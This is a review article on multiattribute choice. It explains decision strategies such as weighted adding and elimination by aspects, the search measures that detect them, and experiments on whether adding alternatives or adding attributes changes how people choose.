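# Number of alternatives and number of attributes as triggers for a change of decision strategy

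## Choice tables, decision strategies and how a change of strategy is seen

When people rent an apartment, hire someone or settle on a plan, they usually face several options that differ in several respects. Psychologists call this multiattribute choice. Since the 1970s they have studied how people choose as well as what they choose, and have found that people do not use a single method. The same person may weigh all the information in one choice and base the next on a single attribute. Time pressure, the layout of the information and the size of the problem all affect which method people use.

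A choice problem can grow in the number of options, which researchers call *alternatives*, or in the number of respects in which they differ, which researchers call *attributes* (called "dimensions" in older papers). A choice table has a row for each alternative, a column for each attribute, and one value in each cell. Another apartment adds a row, and another fact about every apartment, such as its energy rating, adds a column. Four apartments with four attributes make 16 cells. Doubling either the rows or the columns gives 32 cells, so the amount to read is the same.

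Experiments from 1976 onwards nevertheless suggest that extra alternatives push people towards eliminating options, while extra attributes mostly make them more selective about what they read. To judge that claim, readers need to know what the decision strategies are and how a change from one to another can be detected.

### One table, several rules

Suppose someone has scored four apartments from 0 to 10 on four attributes. Higher scores are always better, so a 9 on rent means low rent. Each attribute has a weight for its importance and a cutoff, the lowest score the person will accept.

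| | Rent | Commute | Size | Quiet | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Cutoff | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
| Apartment A | 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 69 |
| Apartment B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
| Apartment C | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 64 |
| Apartment D | 6 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 57 |

The layout follows *Cognitive Effort and Decision Making Strategies* (1986), in which Bettman, Johnson and Payne trained seven adults to apply six different rules to tables of job candidates.

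A person who uses *weighted adding* multiplies each score by the weight of its attribute, sums the products for each apartment and chooses the apartment with the highest total. Here that is A, with a total of 16 + 27 + 18 + 8 = 69.

Under the *additive difference* rule, a person compares two apartments at a time, attribute by attribute, and sums the differences. Apartment A is 3 points worse than B on rent and 3, 4 and 4 points better on the other attributes. The weighted differences sum to −12 + 9 + 8 + 4 = 9, which equals the difference between the apartments' totals. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that this rule always agrees with comparing totals if people count each difference in proportion to its size. If they don't, for instance because they ignore small differences, then with three or more attributes their preferences must be circular for some alternatives: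 x over y, y over z and z over x. He still considered comparison by attribute more natural, because it is easier to judge how far two candidates differ in intelligence than to judge the combined effect of one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability.

A person using the *lexicographic* rule chooses the apartment that scores best on the most important attribute and looks at the next attribute only to break a tie. C scores best on rent, so the person chooses C despite its poor commute.

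Under the *conjunctive* rule, the person checks the apartments against the cutoffs one at a time and rejects each at its first unacceptable score. In the version that Bettman and colleagues taught, the person chooses the first apartment that passes every cutoff. Here A fails on rent, B on quiet, C on commute and D on size, so the person must relax a cutoff or choose in some other way. In the computer simulations that Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) report in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, the program picked at random when no alternative passed.

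*Elimination by aspects* also uses cutoffs, but the person applies them one attribute at a time to all the remaining apartments. The rent cutoff first removes A, then the commute cutoff removes C and the size cutoff removes D, which leaves B. The person takes B without reading its score for quiet, which is below the cutoff.

So weighted adding leads to A and elimination by aspects leads to B. A loses 12 weighted points to B on rent and gains 21 on everything else, but someone using elimination by aspects rejects A on rent before considering those gains. If A scored one point higher on rent, a 5, it would survive every round and elimination by aspects would lead to A too.

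Later experimenters mostly use the version of elimination by aspects just described, with the attributes in strict order of importance. In the version that Tversky (1972) proposed in *Elimination by aspects*, the person picks an aspect at random at each stage, with probability proportional to its weight, and drops every alternative that lacks it. An aspect is a feature that an alternative has or lacks, and Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, explain that a cutoff on a continuous attribute such as price can serve as one. If the four weights above are used as the weights of the four cutoffs, B wins about 55 percent of the time, D 24 percent, C 13 percent, and A, the winner under weighted adding, 8 percent.

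Weighted adding and additive difference are *compensatory* rules, because a good score on one attribute can make up for a bad score on another. The lexicographic rule, the conjunctive rule and elimination by aspects are *noncompensatory*, because a bad score on one attribute can rule out an alternative regardless of its other scores. People also combine the two kinds. In *screening*, they first remove alternatives using partial information and then compare the rest more fully. Someone who screens the four apartments on rent and then uses weighted adding on the remaining three chooses C.

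### A new rule or a narrower view

A person could also choose B without using elimination. Suppose she keeps to weighted adding but reads only rent and commute. The totals are then 43 for A, 46 for B and 45 each for C and D, so B wins again. She has kept her rule, under which a good commute can still make up for a high rent, but has stopped looking at half of the table. An observer who saw only her final choice could not tell whether she had used elimination or weighted adding on fewer attributes.

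In *Contingent Decision Behavior*, a review of how the features of a task affect the way people choose, Payne (1982) followed Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth in separating the acquisition of information from its evaluation. Some features of a task change how much attention people pay to which information, while others change the rule people use to combine it. A *strategy change*, in the strict sense, is a change of rule. *Selective attention to attributes* means using only some of the attributes, or giving most of the weight to a few, whatever the rule. The proposed difference between adding alternatives and adding attributes concerns which of these two occurs.

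A change of attention is hard to distinguish from a change of strategy when the weights become very unequal. If the weight of rent rises to 10 and the other weights fall to 1, weighted adding gives C the highest total, 106, and so selects the same apartment as the lexicographic rule. Wichary and Smolen (2016) build a theory on this equivalence in *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection*. They propose that people attempt a weighted sum in every choice, and that an apparent switch to a simpler rule comes from weights that have become very unequal. On that view, a change of attention could explain every apparent change of strategy. Final choices can hardly show which explanation is right, which is one reason researchers try to record what happens before the choice.

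### Thinking aloud, boards and eye tracking

The oldest approach is to have people think aloud while they choose, or describe their thinking just afterwards, and to code what they say. It is the only one of the three common methods that gives direct evidence of how people combine information. Talking may interfere with the task, though, and people who report afterwards may forget steps or make them up.

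Reisen, Hoffrage and Mast (2008), in *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation*, tested such reports. Students chose one of four mobile phones in each of 30 trials, then worked with an experimenter to write down their strategy as an exact procedure. The 31 usable procedures reproduced 73 percent of their owners' choices, compared with 34 percent for procedures borrowed from other participants and 25 percent expected from guessing. Of the 31 students, 22 described a mixture of elimination and adding. People seem able to say roughly how they choose, although Reisen and colleagues allow that some participants may have constructed a strategy only when asked for one.

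An information board hides the contents of the choice table. In early studies, each cell was a card lying face down. In Mouselab, the software that Payne and colleagues used, a cell opens when the cursor enters it and closes when the cursor leaves, and the program logs the order and timing of these openings. Eye tracking gives similar data by recording where the eyes rest on a fully visible table.

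These instruments give different readings. In a comparison by Gerald Lohse and Eric Johnson, cited by Reisen and colleagues, people under eye tracking looked at a smaller share of the table than people using Mouselab, searched less evenly and moved more by attribute. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, add that nobody has systematically investigated how much most such methods distort the process they record. Comparing conditions within one experiment is therefore safer than comparing levels across experiments that used different instruments.

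### Three measures of search

Researchers usually reduce a search record to three numbers. *A compensation index for multiattribute decision strategies* (Koele and Westenberg, 1995) defines them as follows.

- *Depth* is the share of cells that the person opens. Researchers take a low value as a sign that the person has simplified somehow.
- *Variability* is the standard deviation, across alternatives, of the share of each alternative's cells that the person opens. It is zero when every alternative gets the same amount of reading. Researchers take a high value as a sign of elimination, since people stop reading about an option once they have dropped it.
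- *Pattern* compares two kinds of move. A move to another attribute of the same alternative counts as alternative-wise, and a move to another alternative on the same attribute counts as attribute-wise. The index is the number of alternative-wise moves minus the number of attribute-wise moves, divided by their sum. It runs from −1 (all by attribute) to +1 (all by alternative).

Applied to a person who follows each rule perfectly on the apartment table, reading from top to bottom and left to right, the measures come out like this:

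| Way of choosing | Choice | Depth | Variability | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | A | 1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Additive difference | A | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Lexicographic | C | 0.25 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Conjunctive | none | 0.63 | 0.28 | +0.71 |
| Elimination by aspects | B | 0.56 | 0.21 | −1.00 |
| Weighted adding, rent and commute only | B | 0.50 | 0 | +1.00 |

The last two rows are the two routes to B. Depth is about the same in both, so a fall in depth alone cannot show whether the rule has changed. Variability and pattern can, because the person who eliminates reads more about some apartments than others and moves by attribute, while the person who has narrowed her search to two facts reads both for every apartment and moves by alternative.

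No single measure is enough to identify a strategy, however. The lexicographic rule is fully noncompensatory, yet it gives a variability of zero. Koele and Westenberg therefore proposed a combined index of compensation, depth × (1 − 2 × variability), which is high only when people read a lot and read it evenly. It equals 1 for weighted adding, 0.25 for the lexicographic rule and 0.33 for elimination by aspects. But it also falls to 0.50 when someone keeps weighted adding and reads only half of the attributes, so it does not separate a change of strategy from reading less under the same strategy. Depth and variability are more useful as separate measures. Even then, Koele and Westenberg stress that inferring a named rule from search measures is an inductive guess.

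Payne and colleagues' experiment on time pressure gives an idea of how the measures behave with real people. Sixteen undergraduates chose among sets of four gambles, sometimes with a 15-second limit. The researchers looked for three responses to the limit: faster reading, "filtration" (keeping to the most important information) and a change of strategy. Under the limit, the average time per cell fell from 0.67 to 0.49 seconds, and the share of time on the most probable outcome rose from 37 to 40 percent. The pattern index moved from −0.22 to −0.28, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and attention became less even across attributes. The researchers concluded that all three responses had occurred, but the evidence for a change of strategy looks the weakest. The time limit did not affect unevenness across alternatives, which is the stronger sign of elimination, and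 filtration alone would make attention less even across attributes.

Another weakness of the pattern index is that it depends on the shape of the table. In a table with *n* alternatives and *m* attributes, each cell has *m* − 1 other cells for the same alternative and *n* − 1 for the same attribute. A person who opened cells at random would therefore score about (*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *n* − 2). That is zero for the four-by-four table, −0.57 for twelve apartments on four attributes and +0.57 for four apartments on twelve attributes. Adding alternatives makes search look more attribute-wise even if people choose in the same way as before. *Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy* examined the index under random search, found that it can lead to wrong conclusions about a person's strategy, and derived an alternative. Reisen and colleagues simulated 10,000 random searches for each participant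 and trial, and compared each person's search with that baseline instead of with zero. The chance scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.62, depending on how many attributes the participant had asked to see.

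## Experiments that varied both numbers

If one experiment adds only alternatives and another adds only attributes, their results could differ because of the participants, the instructions or the recording instrument. A fair comparison needs both changes in one experiment. Researchers usually combine every number of alternatives with every number of attributes. For example, three or six apartments with four or eight attributes make four tables, and the researcher can see what happens when one number grows while the other stays fixed.

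### The apartment experiment and its replication

The claim that the number of alternatives and the number of attributes have different effects goes back to an experiment on apartment choice that John Payne published in 1976. Eighteen people chose from sets of 2 to 12 apartments, each described by 4 to 12 attributes. Payne recorded which facts they looked up and had them think aloud.

People choosing between two apartments looked up the same amount of information about each, as weighted adding and the additive difference rule both require. When there were more apartments, they dropped some quickly, after reading little about them. *Structuring and presenting data for testing of automotive electronics to reduce effort* (2021), which applies Payne's findings to the decisions of people who test car electronics, adds that people used the conjunctive rule and elimination by aspects early in the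 process to reduce the number of alternatives.

In his 1982 review, Payne reported that 17 of the 18 people shifted in this way, but he found no evidence that extra attributes changed anyone's underlying strategy. The theory he was examining had not predicted this asymmetry between alternatives and attributes, and explanations for it came later. The theory held that people turn to rules such as elimination by aspects when a task becomes more complex, because those rules require less processing. It counted the number of attributes, the number of alternatives and time pressure as sources of complexity.

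Payne notes that people seemed to search more by attribute as alternatives were added, but that this effect was weaker than the shift to noncompensatory rules, and that people differed widely in which direction of search they preferred. Even this weaker effect should be partly discounted, because the pattern index depends on the shape of the table. With four attributes, random search alone would lower the index by more than a full point as alternatives were added over Payne's range. The case for a change of strategy rests mainly on uneven reading and on spoken remarks about rejecting an apartment, which do not have this flaw.

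Richard Olshavsky replicated and extended Payne's study in 1979. He too found that the choice rule depended on the number of alternatives but not on the number of attributes. He also found that people processed attributes more selectively when there were more of them, which Payne had not reported. This finding is the origin of the second half of the claim, that people respond to extra attributes by becoming more selective while keeping the same rule.

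Payne reviewed both experiments in 1982. He considered the hypothesis that complexity changes how people evaluate and choose "strongly supported" for the number of alternatives, but less supported for the number of attributes. Earlier studies had found that people chose less consistently when given more information about each alternative. He suggested that selective reading could explain this, since people might attend to a different part of the larger table each time.

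Many later writers summarize this literature by saying that people turn to noncompensatory strategies when there are more alternatives "and/or" more attributes. This merges the result Payne considered strong with the one he considered weak.

### Loan officers and job candidates

Most participants in the early experiments made consumer choices, and experts might behave differently. A banker who has assessed hundreds of loan applications might follow the same routine regardless of how many there are. Biggs and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Task Size and Similarity on the Decision Behavior of Bank Loan Officers* (1985). Eleven experienced loan officers chose among candidate companies while the researchers recorded their search on information boards and had them think aloud.

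As the task grew, the officers' behaviour became more consistent with noncompensatory strategies. It shifted towards compensatory strategies when the companies' loan profiles were similar. When size and similarity both varied, the officers behaved as if they dealt with one and then the other.

This extends the general finding to professionals, but it does little to separate the effect of alternatives from that of attributes. Biggs and colleagues define task size as the number of alternatives, the number of attributes or both, and report its effect as a single factor. The similarity result means that the choice of rule depends on how similar the alternatives are as well as on how many there are. For example, twelve near-copies of one loan application may not lead to the same elimination as twelve very different ones.

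*The impact of task complexity on information use in multi‐attribute decision making* (Timmermans, 1993) gives clearer evidence on the number of alternatives. Forty-eight people chose the most suitable candidate for a job opening in problems that varied both the number of candidates and the number of attributes describing them. Timmermans classified the judgments people made while reaching a decision and the decision rules they used.

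More candidates led to more elimination, as in Payne's experiment. In their individual judgments, people most often compared a candidate's value on one attribute with an absolute standard, as in "five years of experience is enough". This is the basic step of both the conjunctive rule and elimination by aspects. People made such judgments more often early in the process than late, so the early phase again looks like screening.

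Most judgments were positive, but the positive share fell as the problems became more complex and as each decision went on. People made significantly more judgments, especially positive ones, about the candidate they finally chose than about the others. We would expect this if people stopped discussing candidates once they had dropped them. But it could also happen if people settled on a favourite early and then looked for reasons to support it, so it is weaker evidence of elimination than the rules Timmermans coded directly.

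### Extra alternatives also reduce the attributes people use

Timmermans also found that people used fewer attributes to evaluate candidates when more candidates were added. The simple version of the claim does not predict this effect. Under that version, people narrow the set of attributes they consider in response to extra attributes.

Grebitus and Roosen (2018), in *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity*, found much the same thing with a different method and larger samples. They used discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical products so that researchers can estimate how much each attribute matters to them. These estimates usually assume that people consider everything on the screen. Grebitus and Roosen tested that assumption with eye tracking in two laboratory experiments in the United States, with 109 and 117 participants.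 They varied the number of product attributes and offered either two or four alternatives.

Participants ignored single attributes and entire alternatives. They ignored attributes significantly more with four alternatives than with two. Grebitus and Roosen therefore conclude that surveys with two alternatives are better than those with four. They also found that correcting the estimates for ignored information made a bigger difference in the more complex designs.

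A fall in the number of attributes used could be a separate response, in which people facing more alternatives decide to consider fewer facts about each, or it could be a by-product of elimination. In the four-apartment example, elimination by aspects uses an average of 2.25 facts per apartment instead of four, and none of them concerns quiet. Someone who switched to it from the rule that uses all four facts would appear to have become more selective about attributes, although she had only stopped when one apartment was left.

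The by-product explanation works only if people switch rules. Suppose a person uses elimination by aspects throughout, and each cutoff removes half of the remaining alternatives. She needs one attribute to choose from two alternatives, two to choose from four, and three or four to choose from twelve, so adding alternatives would make her look at more attributes. The rise in neglect that Grebitus and Roosen saw between two and four alternatives therefore suggests either that some participants gave up a compensatory rule or that they deliberately considered fewer attributes without changing rules. Eye movements that show only which attributes people skipped cannot distinguish between these explanations.

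The link between each trigger and its response is looser than the usual summary implies. Adding alternatives leads people to eliminate some of them and to use fewer attributes. In Payne's and Olshavsky's experiments, adding attributes did not lead to elimination, but in Olshavsky's it did lead to selective processing. A change of strategy therefore seems to follow only from adding alternatives, while selective attention can follow from adding either.

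Survey researchers have also questioned whether the number of attributes is the right thing to measure. In *How do respondents process stated choice experiments?*, Hensher (2006) randomly assigned each of a group of car commuters in Sydney to one of 16 survey designs, which differed in the number of attributes and the range and levels of their values, among other things. The number of attributes people ignored depended on the size of the design, but also on how far the values were from the commuter's usual trip, how many choices the commuter had to make, income, and whether the commuter could add attributes together, such as combining fuel and tolls into a single cost.

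Hensher concludes that relevance matters more than the amount of information. This raises a problem for every experiment in this group, because a researcher who lengthens a list of attributes will often start with the obvious ones, such as rent and location, and then add less important ones. People may skip the additions because they do not care about them, and would have skipped them in a short list too. This is less of a problem with alternatives, since a twelfth apartment can easily be the best one. Weller, Oehlmann and colleagues (2014), in *Stated and inferred attribute non-attendance in a design of designs approach*, still described it as unclear why respondents ignore attributes, and set up 16 samples that differed in the number of choices, alternatives or attributes.

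### An experiment that doubled both numbers

A Dutch experiment, reported in *Do information search patterns reflect integration rules?* (Kerstholt, 1990), produced apparently contrary results. It started from a conflict between two research traditions. Researchers who used information boards kept concluding that people eliminate alternatives, while those who fitted equations to people's final judgments kept finding that a simple weighted sum predicted those judgments well. Kerstholt suspected that uneven search does not always mean people combine information in a noncompensatory way.

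Twenty-one men with an average age of about 19 imagined renting a home. They first rated how attractive they found each value of eight attributes, such as a rent of 300, 600 or 900 guilders, and ranked the attributes by importance. Each man then made four choices on a computerised information board, one for each combination of three or six apartments with four or eight attributes. Kerstholt avoided apartments that were obviously the best and balanced the order of the four tables. She also gave different men different sets of four attributes, which helps with the problem of relevance.

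The average results for the four tables were as follows. The third column gives the standard deviation, across apartments, of the number of facts a man opened. The fourth and fifth columns are calculated from Kerstholt's figures.

| Table | Share of cells opened | Unevenness, in facts | Unevenness, as a share of the attributes | Facts opened per apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 apartments, 4 attributes | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 3.0 |
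| 6 apartments, 4 attributes | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| 3 apartments, 8 attributes | 0.63 | 1.67 | 0.21 | 5.0 |
| 6 apartments, 8 attributes | 0.47 | 1.73 | 0.22 | 3.8 |

The men opened a significantly smaller share of the cells when there were more apartments or more attributes. They opened the same share, 63 percent, in the two middle-sized tables, which both had 24 cells, one because the number of apartments had doubled and the other because the number of attributes had.

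Kerstholt found a significant effect of attributes, and none of alternatives, on unevenness across apartments, the usual sign of elimination. This is the reverse of what Payne and Olshavsky found, probably because Kerstholt measured unevenness in numbers of facts, which allows twice as large a spread with eight attributes as with four. If someone reads all of one apartment's facts and half of another's, the gap is two facts in a table with four attributes and four facts in a table with eight. Dividing by the number of attributes, as Koele and Westenberg's definition of variability does, removes nearly all of the difference and puts the four values between 0.19 and 0.23. On that measure, neither number had much effect on unevenness.

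This also changes the meaning of Kerstholt's main result. To find out whether the men had changed their rule, Kerstholt computed a weighted total for every apartment from each man's own ratings and rankings, and then calculated how close his choice came to the best total:

relative agreement = (total of the chosen apartment − lowest total) / (highest total − lowest total)

The score is 1 for the apartment that weighted adding selects and 0 for the worst one. In the four-apartment example, elimination by aspects selects apartment B, which would score (60 − 57) / (69 − 57) = 0.25. If the men had moved from weighted adding to elimination as the tables grew, their scores should have fallen. With four attributes, the average score was 0.75 for three apartments and 0.89 for six. With eight attributes, it was 0.67 for three apartments and 0.83 for six. Neither the number of apartments nor the number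 of attributes had a significant effect, and the averages were higher with six apartments than with three. Results were similar when the scores were calculated without importance weights.

Search had become more uneven while agreement with the weighted sum stayed the same, which Kerstholt took as a sign that search patterns cannot be translated directly into rules. The men read a smaller part of the larger tables, but when unevenness is expressed as a share, they spread their reading about as unevenly as before. Their choices also fitted a weighted sum about as well as before, so the results are what one would expect if they had not changed strategy.

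They may not have been using pure weighted adding in the smallest table either. Their variability there was 0.19, close to the 0.21 that perfect elimination by aspects produces in the four-apartment example. However, someone who opened three-quarters of the cells haphazardly would score nearly as high.

Kerstholt's broader warning is still sound, and it applies to Payne's experiment too. People may open cells they do not use, for example to justify a choice they have already made. They may also use facts they have not opened, by inferring them from facts they have. And a person who is adding up points can stop reading about an apartment because it is already too far behind to catch up. Her search is then uneven, and an observer would record elimination, even though her rule is compensatory and her final choice agrees with the weighted sum.

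The men found the choices significantly harder when there were more attributes, but not when there were more apartments. On a nine-point scale, they rated the difficulty of choices with four attributes at 3.5 for three apartments and 2.9 for six, and of those with eight attributes at 4.6 and 4.7. Their confidence in their choices stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 in all four conditions. If people changed their rule whenever a choice felt harder, extra attributes should have been a stronger trigger than extra apartments.

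### Whether the ranges were comparable

Payne's experiment supports the asymmetry, but Kerstholt's gives it little support. One difference between the experiments is how widely each researcher varied the numbers of alternatives and attributes.

Payne increased the number of alternatives sixfold, from 2 to 12, but the number of attributes only threefold, from 4 to 12. A sixfold increase in attributes would have required 24 attributes. Starting from the smallest table, with two apartments and four attributes, the full increase in apartments raises the number of cells from 8 to 48, while the full increase in attributes raises it only to 24. Some of the apparent difference between the effects of alternatives and attributes could therefore be due to the larger increase in alternatives.

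The larger tables do not settle the matter. With twelve apartments, going from 4 to 12 attributes adds 96 cells, more than any change in the number of apartments adds to a table with four attributes. But most people who face twelve apartments are already eliminating some of them, so extra attributes can cause few further switches to elimination. The tables with two apartments are informative because people still use compensatory rules there, but the extra attributes add only 16 cells to them.

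The starting points also differ in kind, because two is the smallest number of alternatives that makes a choice. With two apartments, rejecting one is the same as choosing the other, so a first stage cannot leave several to compare. A third apartment makes such a stage possible. Nothing similar happens between four attributes and twelve. Payne's range for alternatives includes the step from two to more than two, and so does the range of Grebitus and Roosen, who found an effect although they went only from two to four.

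Kerstholt doubled both the number of apartments, from three to six, and the number of attributes. The results strengthen the concern that unequal ranges produced the asymmetry Payne found, but they do not prove it. Six apartments may be too few to make elimination worthwhile, so the asymmetry might still appear if both numbers were doubled again, to twelve apartments in the largest set.

*A Developmental Study of Cognitive Processes in Decision Making* (1989) used a similarly even design with young people. Its 75 participants, aged 12 to 23, peeled stickers off the cells of a table to reveal facts about 3 or 6 alternatives with 6 or 12 features each. Its main results concern age. Older participants examined no more cells than younger ones, but in a different order. Haphazard search had declined significantly by age 14, and a search pattern like that of elimination by aspects was clear by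 16. Uneven reading at the youngest ages may therefore reflect a lack of any system rather than a strategy.

A better test would start the numbers of alternatives and attributes at the same low value, multiply them by the same factors and extend both to at least twelve. It would include pairs of tables with the same number of cells, such as two apartments with twelve attributes and six apartments with four. If people eliminated apartments when choosing among the six but not between the two, the amount of information could not be the reason.

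### How far the small samples limit the conclusion

Payne had 18 participants, Biggs and colleagues 11, Kerstholt 21 and Timmermans 48. Whether these samples are large enough depends on whether the claim in question is about the number of alternatives or the number of attributes.

A sample of 18 people is enough to establish that the number of alternatives has an effect. If 17 of 18 people shift, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of similar people who would shift runs from 73 percent to almost 100. The exact rate is less certain than this suggests, because it varies with the task. Payne reports that only 14 of 25 people shifted in a later study of gambles that he ran with Myron Braunstein. But several teams have found more elimination when people chose among more apartments, gambles or job candidates, and a chance result in one small sample could not explain those findings.

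The evidence for the claim about attributes is weaker because it rests on the absence of an effect. Even if none of Payne's 18 participants had changed strategy when attributes were added, the data would still be compatible with a change in up to 18 percent of people. Comparing averages is no more sensitive. With 21 people who each face every condition, as in Kerstholt's experiment, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.64 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium to large. Any of these experiments could easily have failed to detect a modest tendency to eliminate more as attributes are added.

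The samples are large enough to rule out equal effects of the number of alternatives and the number of attributes over the ranges Payne used, since 17 of 18 people changed strategy when alternatives were added and none or a few did when attributes were added. They are too small to show that adding attributes never triggers a change. Grebitus and Roosen used much larger samples, but they measured which information people ignored, and that alone is not enough to identify the decision rule people used.

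| Experiment | People and task | Numbers compared | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne 1976 | 18 people choosing apartments | 2 to 12 alternatives, 4 to 12 attributes | More alternatives: 17 of 18 moved to elimination. More attributes: no evidence of a change of strategy |
| Olshavsky 1979 | Replication and extension of Payne 1976 | Both varied | More alternatives: change of rule. More attributes: same rule, more selective processing |
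| Biggs and colleagues | 11 bank loan officers choosing among companies | Combined as "task size" | Larger tasks: more noncompensatory behaviour |
| Kerstholt | 21 men choosing apartments | 3 and 6 alternatives, 4 and 8 attributes | Both: smaller share of cells opened, no significant change in agreement with a weighted sum. More attributes: more uneven search in raw counts, almost no difference as a share |
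| Timmermans | 48 people choosing job candidates | Both varied | More alternatives: more elimination and fewer attributes used |
| Grebitus and Roosen | 109 and 117 people choosing products | 2 and 4 alternatives, attributes also varied | More alternatives: more attributes ignored |

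## What people do when alternatives are added

When Payne and Timmermans gave people more apartments or job candidates to choose from, people eliminated more of them. A person eliminating alternatives has to decide where to start, how strict to be, and when to stop. Each of these decisions can change which alternative the person chooses.

### Screening step by step

Suppose we add four more apartments, E to H, to the four from the earlier example. The weights are still 4, 3, 2 and 1, and every cutoff is still 5. The last column shows what happens to each apartment if a person screens on rent and then on commute.

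| | Rent | Commute | Size | Quiet | Weighted total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment A | 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 69 | Out on rent |
| Apartment B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 60 | Survives |
| Apartment C | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 64 | Out on commute |
| Apartment D | 6 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 57 | Survives |
| Apartment E | 8 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 66 | Survives |
| Apartment F | 3 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 61 | Out on rent |
| Apartment G | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 63 | Survives |
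| Apartment H | 7 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 60 | Out on commute |

The person first picks an attribute, most likely one she cares a lot about, which here is rent. She sets a cutoff and reads down the rent column. A and F miss the cutoff, so she drops them without reading their other scores, even though they score higher than every other apartment on the other three attributes combined. She then reads the commute scores of the six remaining apartments. C and H miss the commute cutoff, which leaves B, D, E and G.

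If she keeps eliminating, as in elimination by aspects, D fails on size, B and E fail on quiet, and only G remains. If she stops here and uses weighted adding on the four remaining apartments, she chooses E, which has 66 points against 63 for G. If she had not screened at all, she would have chosen A. The same weights and cutoffs can lead to three different apartments, depending on how long she eliminates.

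The order of the attributes matters only if she stops screening early. The same four apartments pass the rent and commute cutoffs whichever she applies first. But if she applies only one cutoff before comparing the remaining apartments in full, she chooses E after screening on rent and A after screening on commute. Small changes in a cutoff can matter as much. With a rent cutoff of 4, A would pass both cutoffs and win the final comparison.

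*Observing Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Johnson, Hardie and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes screening from ranking. People screen when they compare an alternative with an outside standard, such as a feature it must or must not have, and rank when they compare the alternatives with one another. They can do both within one choice. In the paper's example, a person buying a computer for games rules out every machine without a fast graphics board, gives extra credit to the one with the fastest processor, and then trades off brand against price.

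The format of the information affects whether people compare alternatives directly or judge them against standards. Payne's review cites an experiment by O. Huber in which people made more direct comparisons and used standards less when the information was in numbers than when it was in words. So people may screen apartments less readily when given a table of scores like the one above than when given verbal descriptions of the same apartments.

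A fixed cutoff is also not the only way for one bad score to rule out an alternative. Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice*, propose that people compare two alternatives by their largest gain and largest loss. A person prefers the new alternative if

largest gain − M × largest loss > 0

where M is her sensitivity to losses. Compared with E, apartment A gains at most 5 points (on quiet) and loses at most 4 (on rent). With M = 1 the result is 5 − 4 = 1, so she prefers A. With M = 1.5 it is 5 − 6 = −1, so she does not. She does not prefer E to A either, and the pair stays undecided. Under this rule a good score can make up for a bad one, but only up to a point. Dubey and colleagues tested the rule in simulations without human participants, so whether people use it is an open question.

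A drawback of elimination is that it does not necessarily rank the rejected alternatives. Payne imagines someone who has eliminated all but one alternative and then learns that it is no longer available. She may have to start again, whereas weighted adding would have given her a runner-up. If she expects that her favourite might become unavailable, a compensatory rule could save her effort overall. Screening followed by weighted adding is a middle course, and in the example it lets someone who loses E turn to G.

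The last step, comparing the remaining alternatives, may involve very few of them. The University of Basel's *For complex decisions, narrow them down to two* (2020) describes two experiments in which 139 people chose foods while researchers recorded their eye movements. People usually focused on the two most promising options, and the sooner they did so, the faster they decided. This fits a final comparison among the remaining alternatives, but people could also narrow their attention this way without applying any cutoff, by looking more at whatever seems good so far.

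With very large sets, some people may never compare all the options. *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice* compares models of how people choose from 9, 16, 25 or 36 alternatives. The model that generally fits best combines a form of satisficing, in which people take an option that seems good enough, with an effect of gaze, in which an option becomes more attractive as the person looks at it. With nine alternatives, a model in which people gather and compare evidence about the options fits about as well.

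### Where the shift begins

With two alternatives, most people read nearly everything. In Payne's apartment experiment, they looked up the same amount about both apartments. The next larger set had six apartments, so in his results the shift in strategy starts somewhere above two alternatives and no higher than about six.

In 2016, Martin Meißner, Harmen Oppewal and Joel Huber compared choices between two holiday packages with choices among five. People looked at 92 percent of the information when there were two packages and 69 percent when there were five. The number of fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on something, rose from about 33 to about 61. People therefore worked harder on the larger set but spent less effort on each package, making about 16 fixations per package with two packages and 12 with five.

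Other experiments suggest that many people eliminate alternatives even when they have only four. Most of the students who chose among four mobile phones for Reisen and colleagues described a mixture of eliminating phones and adding up attribute values. Grebitus and Roosen's participants ignored more attributes with four products than with two. The men in Kerstholt's experiment, however, spread their reading about as unevenly over three apartments as over six. None of these experiments added alternatives one at a time, so they cannot show whether people change strategy gradually or abruptly at a certain number.

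There may be no single number of alternatives at which people change strategy, because people differ. In a 1978 experiment reported in *Risky choice*, John Payne and Myron Braunstein varied the number of gambles people chose from. Each gamble had three possible outcomes, and the researchers recorded response times and the information people looked up. Most participants searched in ways that did not fit compensatory rules, and the fit worsened as the number of gambles increased. But a much smaller share of people shifted strategy than in the apartment experiment: 14 of 25, or 56 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 76 percent.

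The lower figure could be explained by the way a gamble's attributes depend on one another. A person can judge a rent of 900 dollars by itself, but a 60 percent chance of winning means little until she knows how much she could win, so it is harder to set a sensible cutoff on one attribute of a gamble. Payne cites supporting work by Rosen and Rosenkoetter, in which people processed information more by alternative when the attributes were interdependent. Some of the eleven who did not shift may also have already been using a noncompensatory rule with the smallest sets.

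Behaviour keeps changing well beyond six alternatives. In *Impact of choice set complexity on decoy effects*, Stanley and Wedell (2024) had people choose groceries from sets of 3, 9 and 15 products while tracking their eye movements. As the sets grew, people attended to a smaller share of the information, compared products more by attribute and made worse choices. They also became more likely to use the lexicographic rule, which picks the product that is best on the most important attribute.

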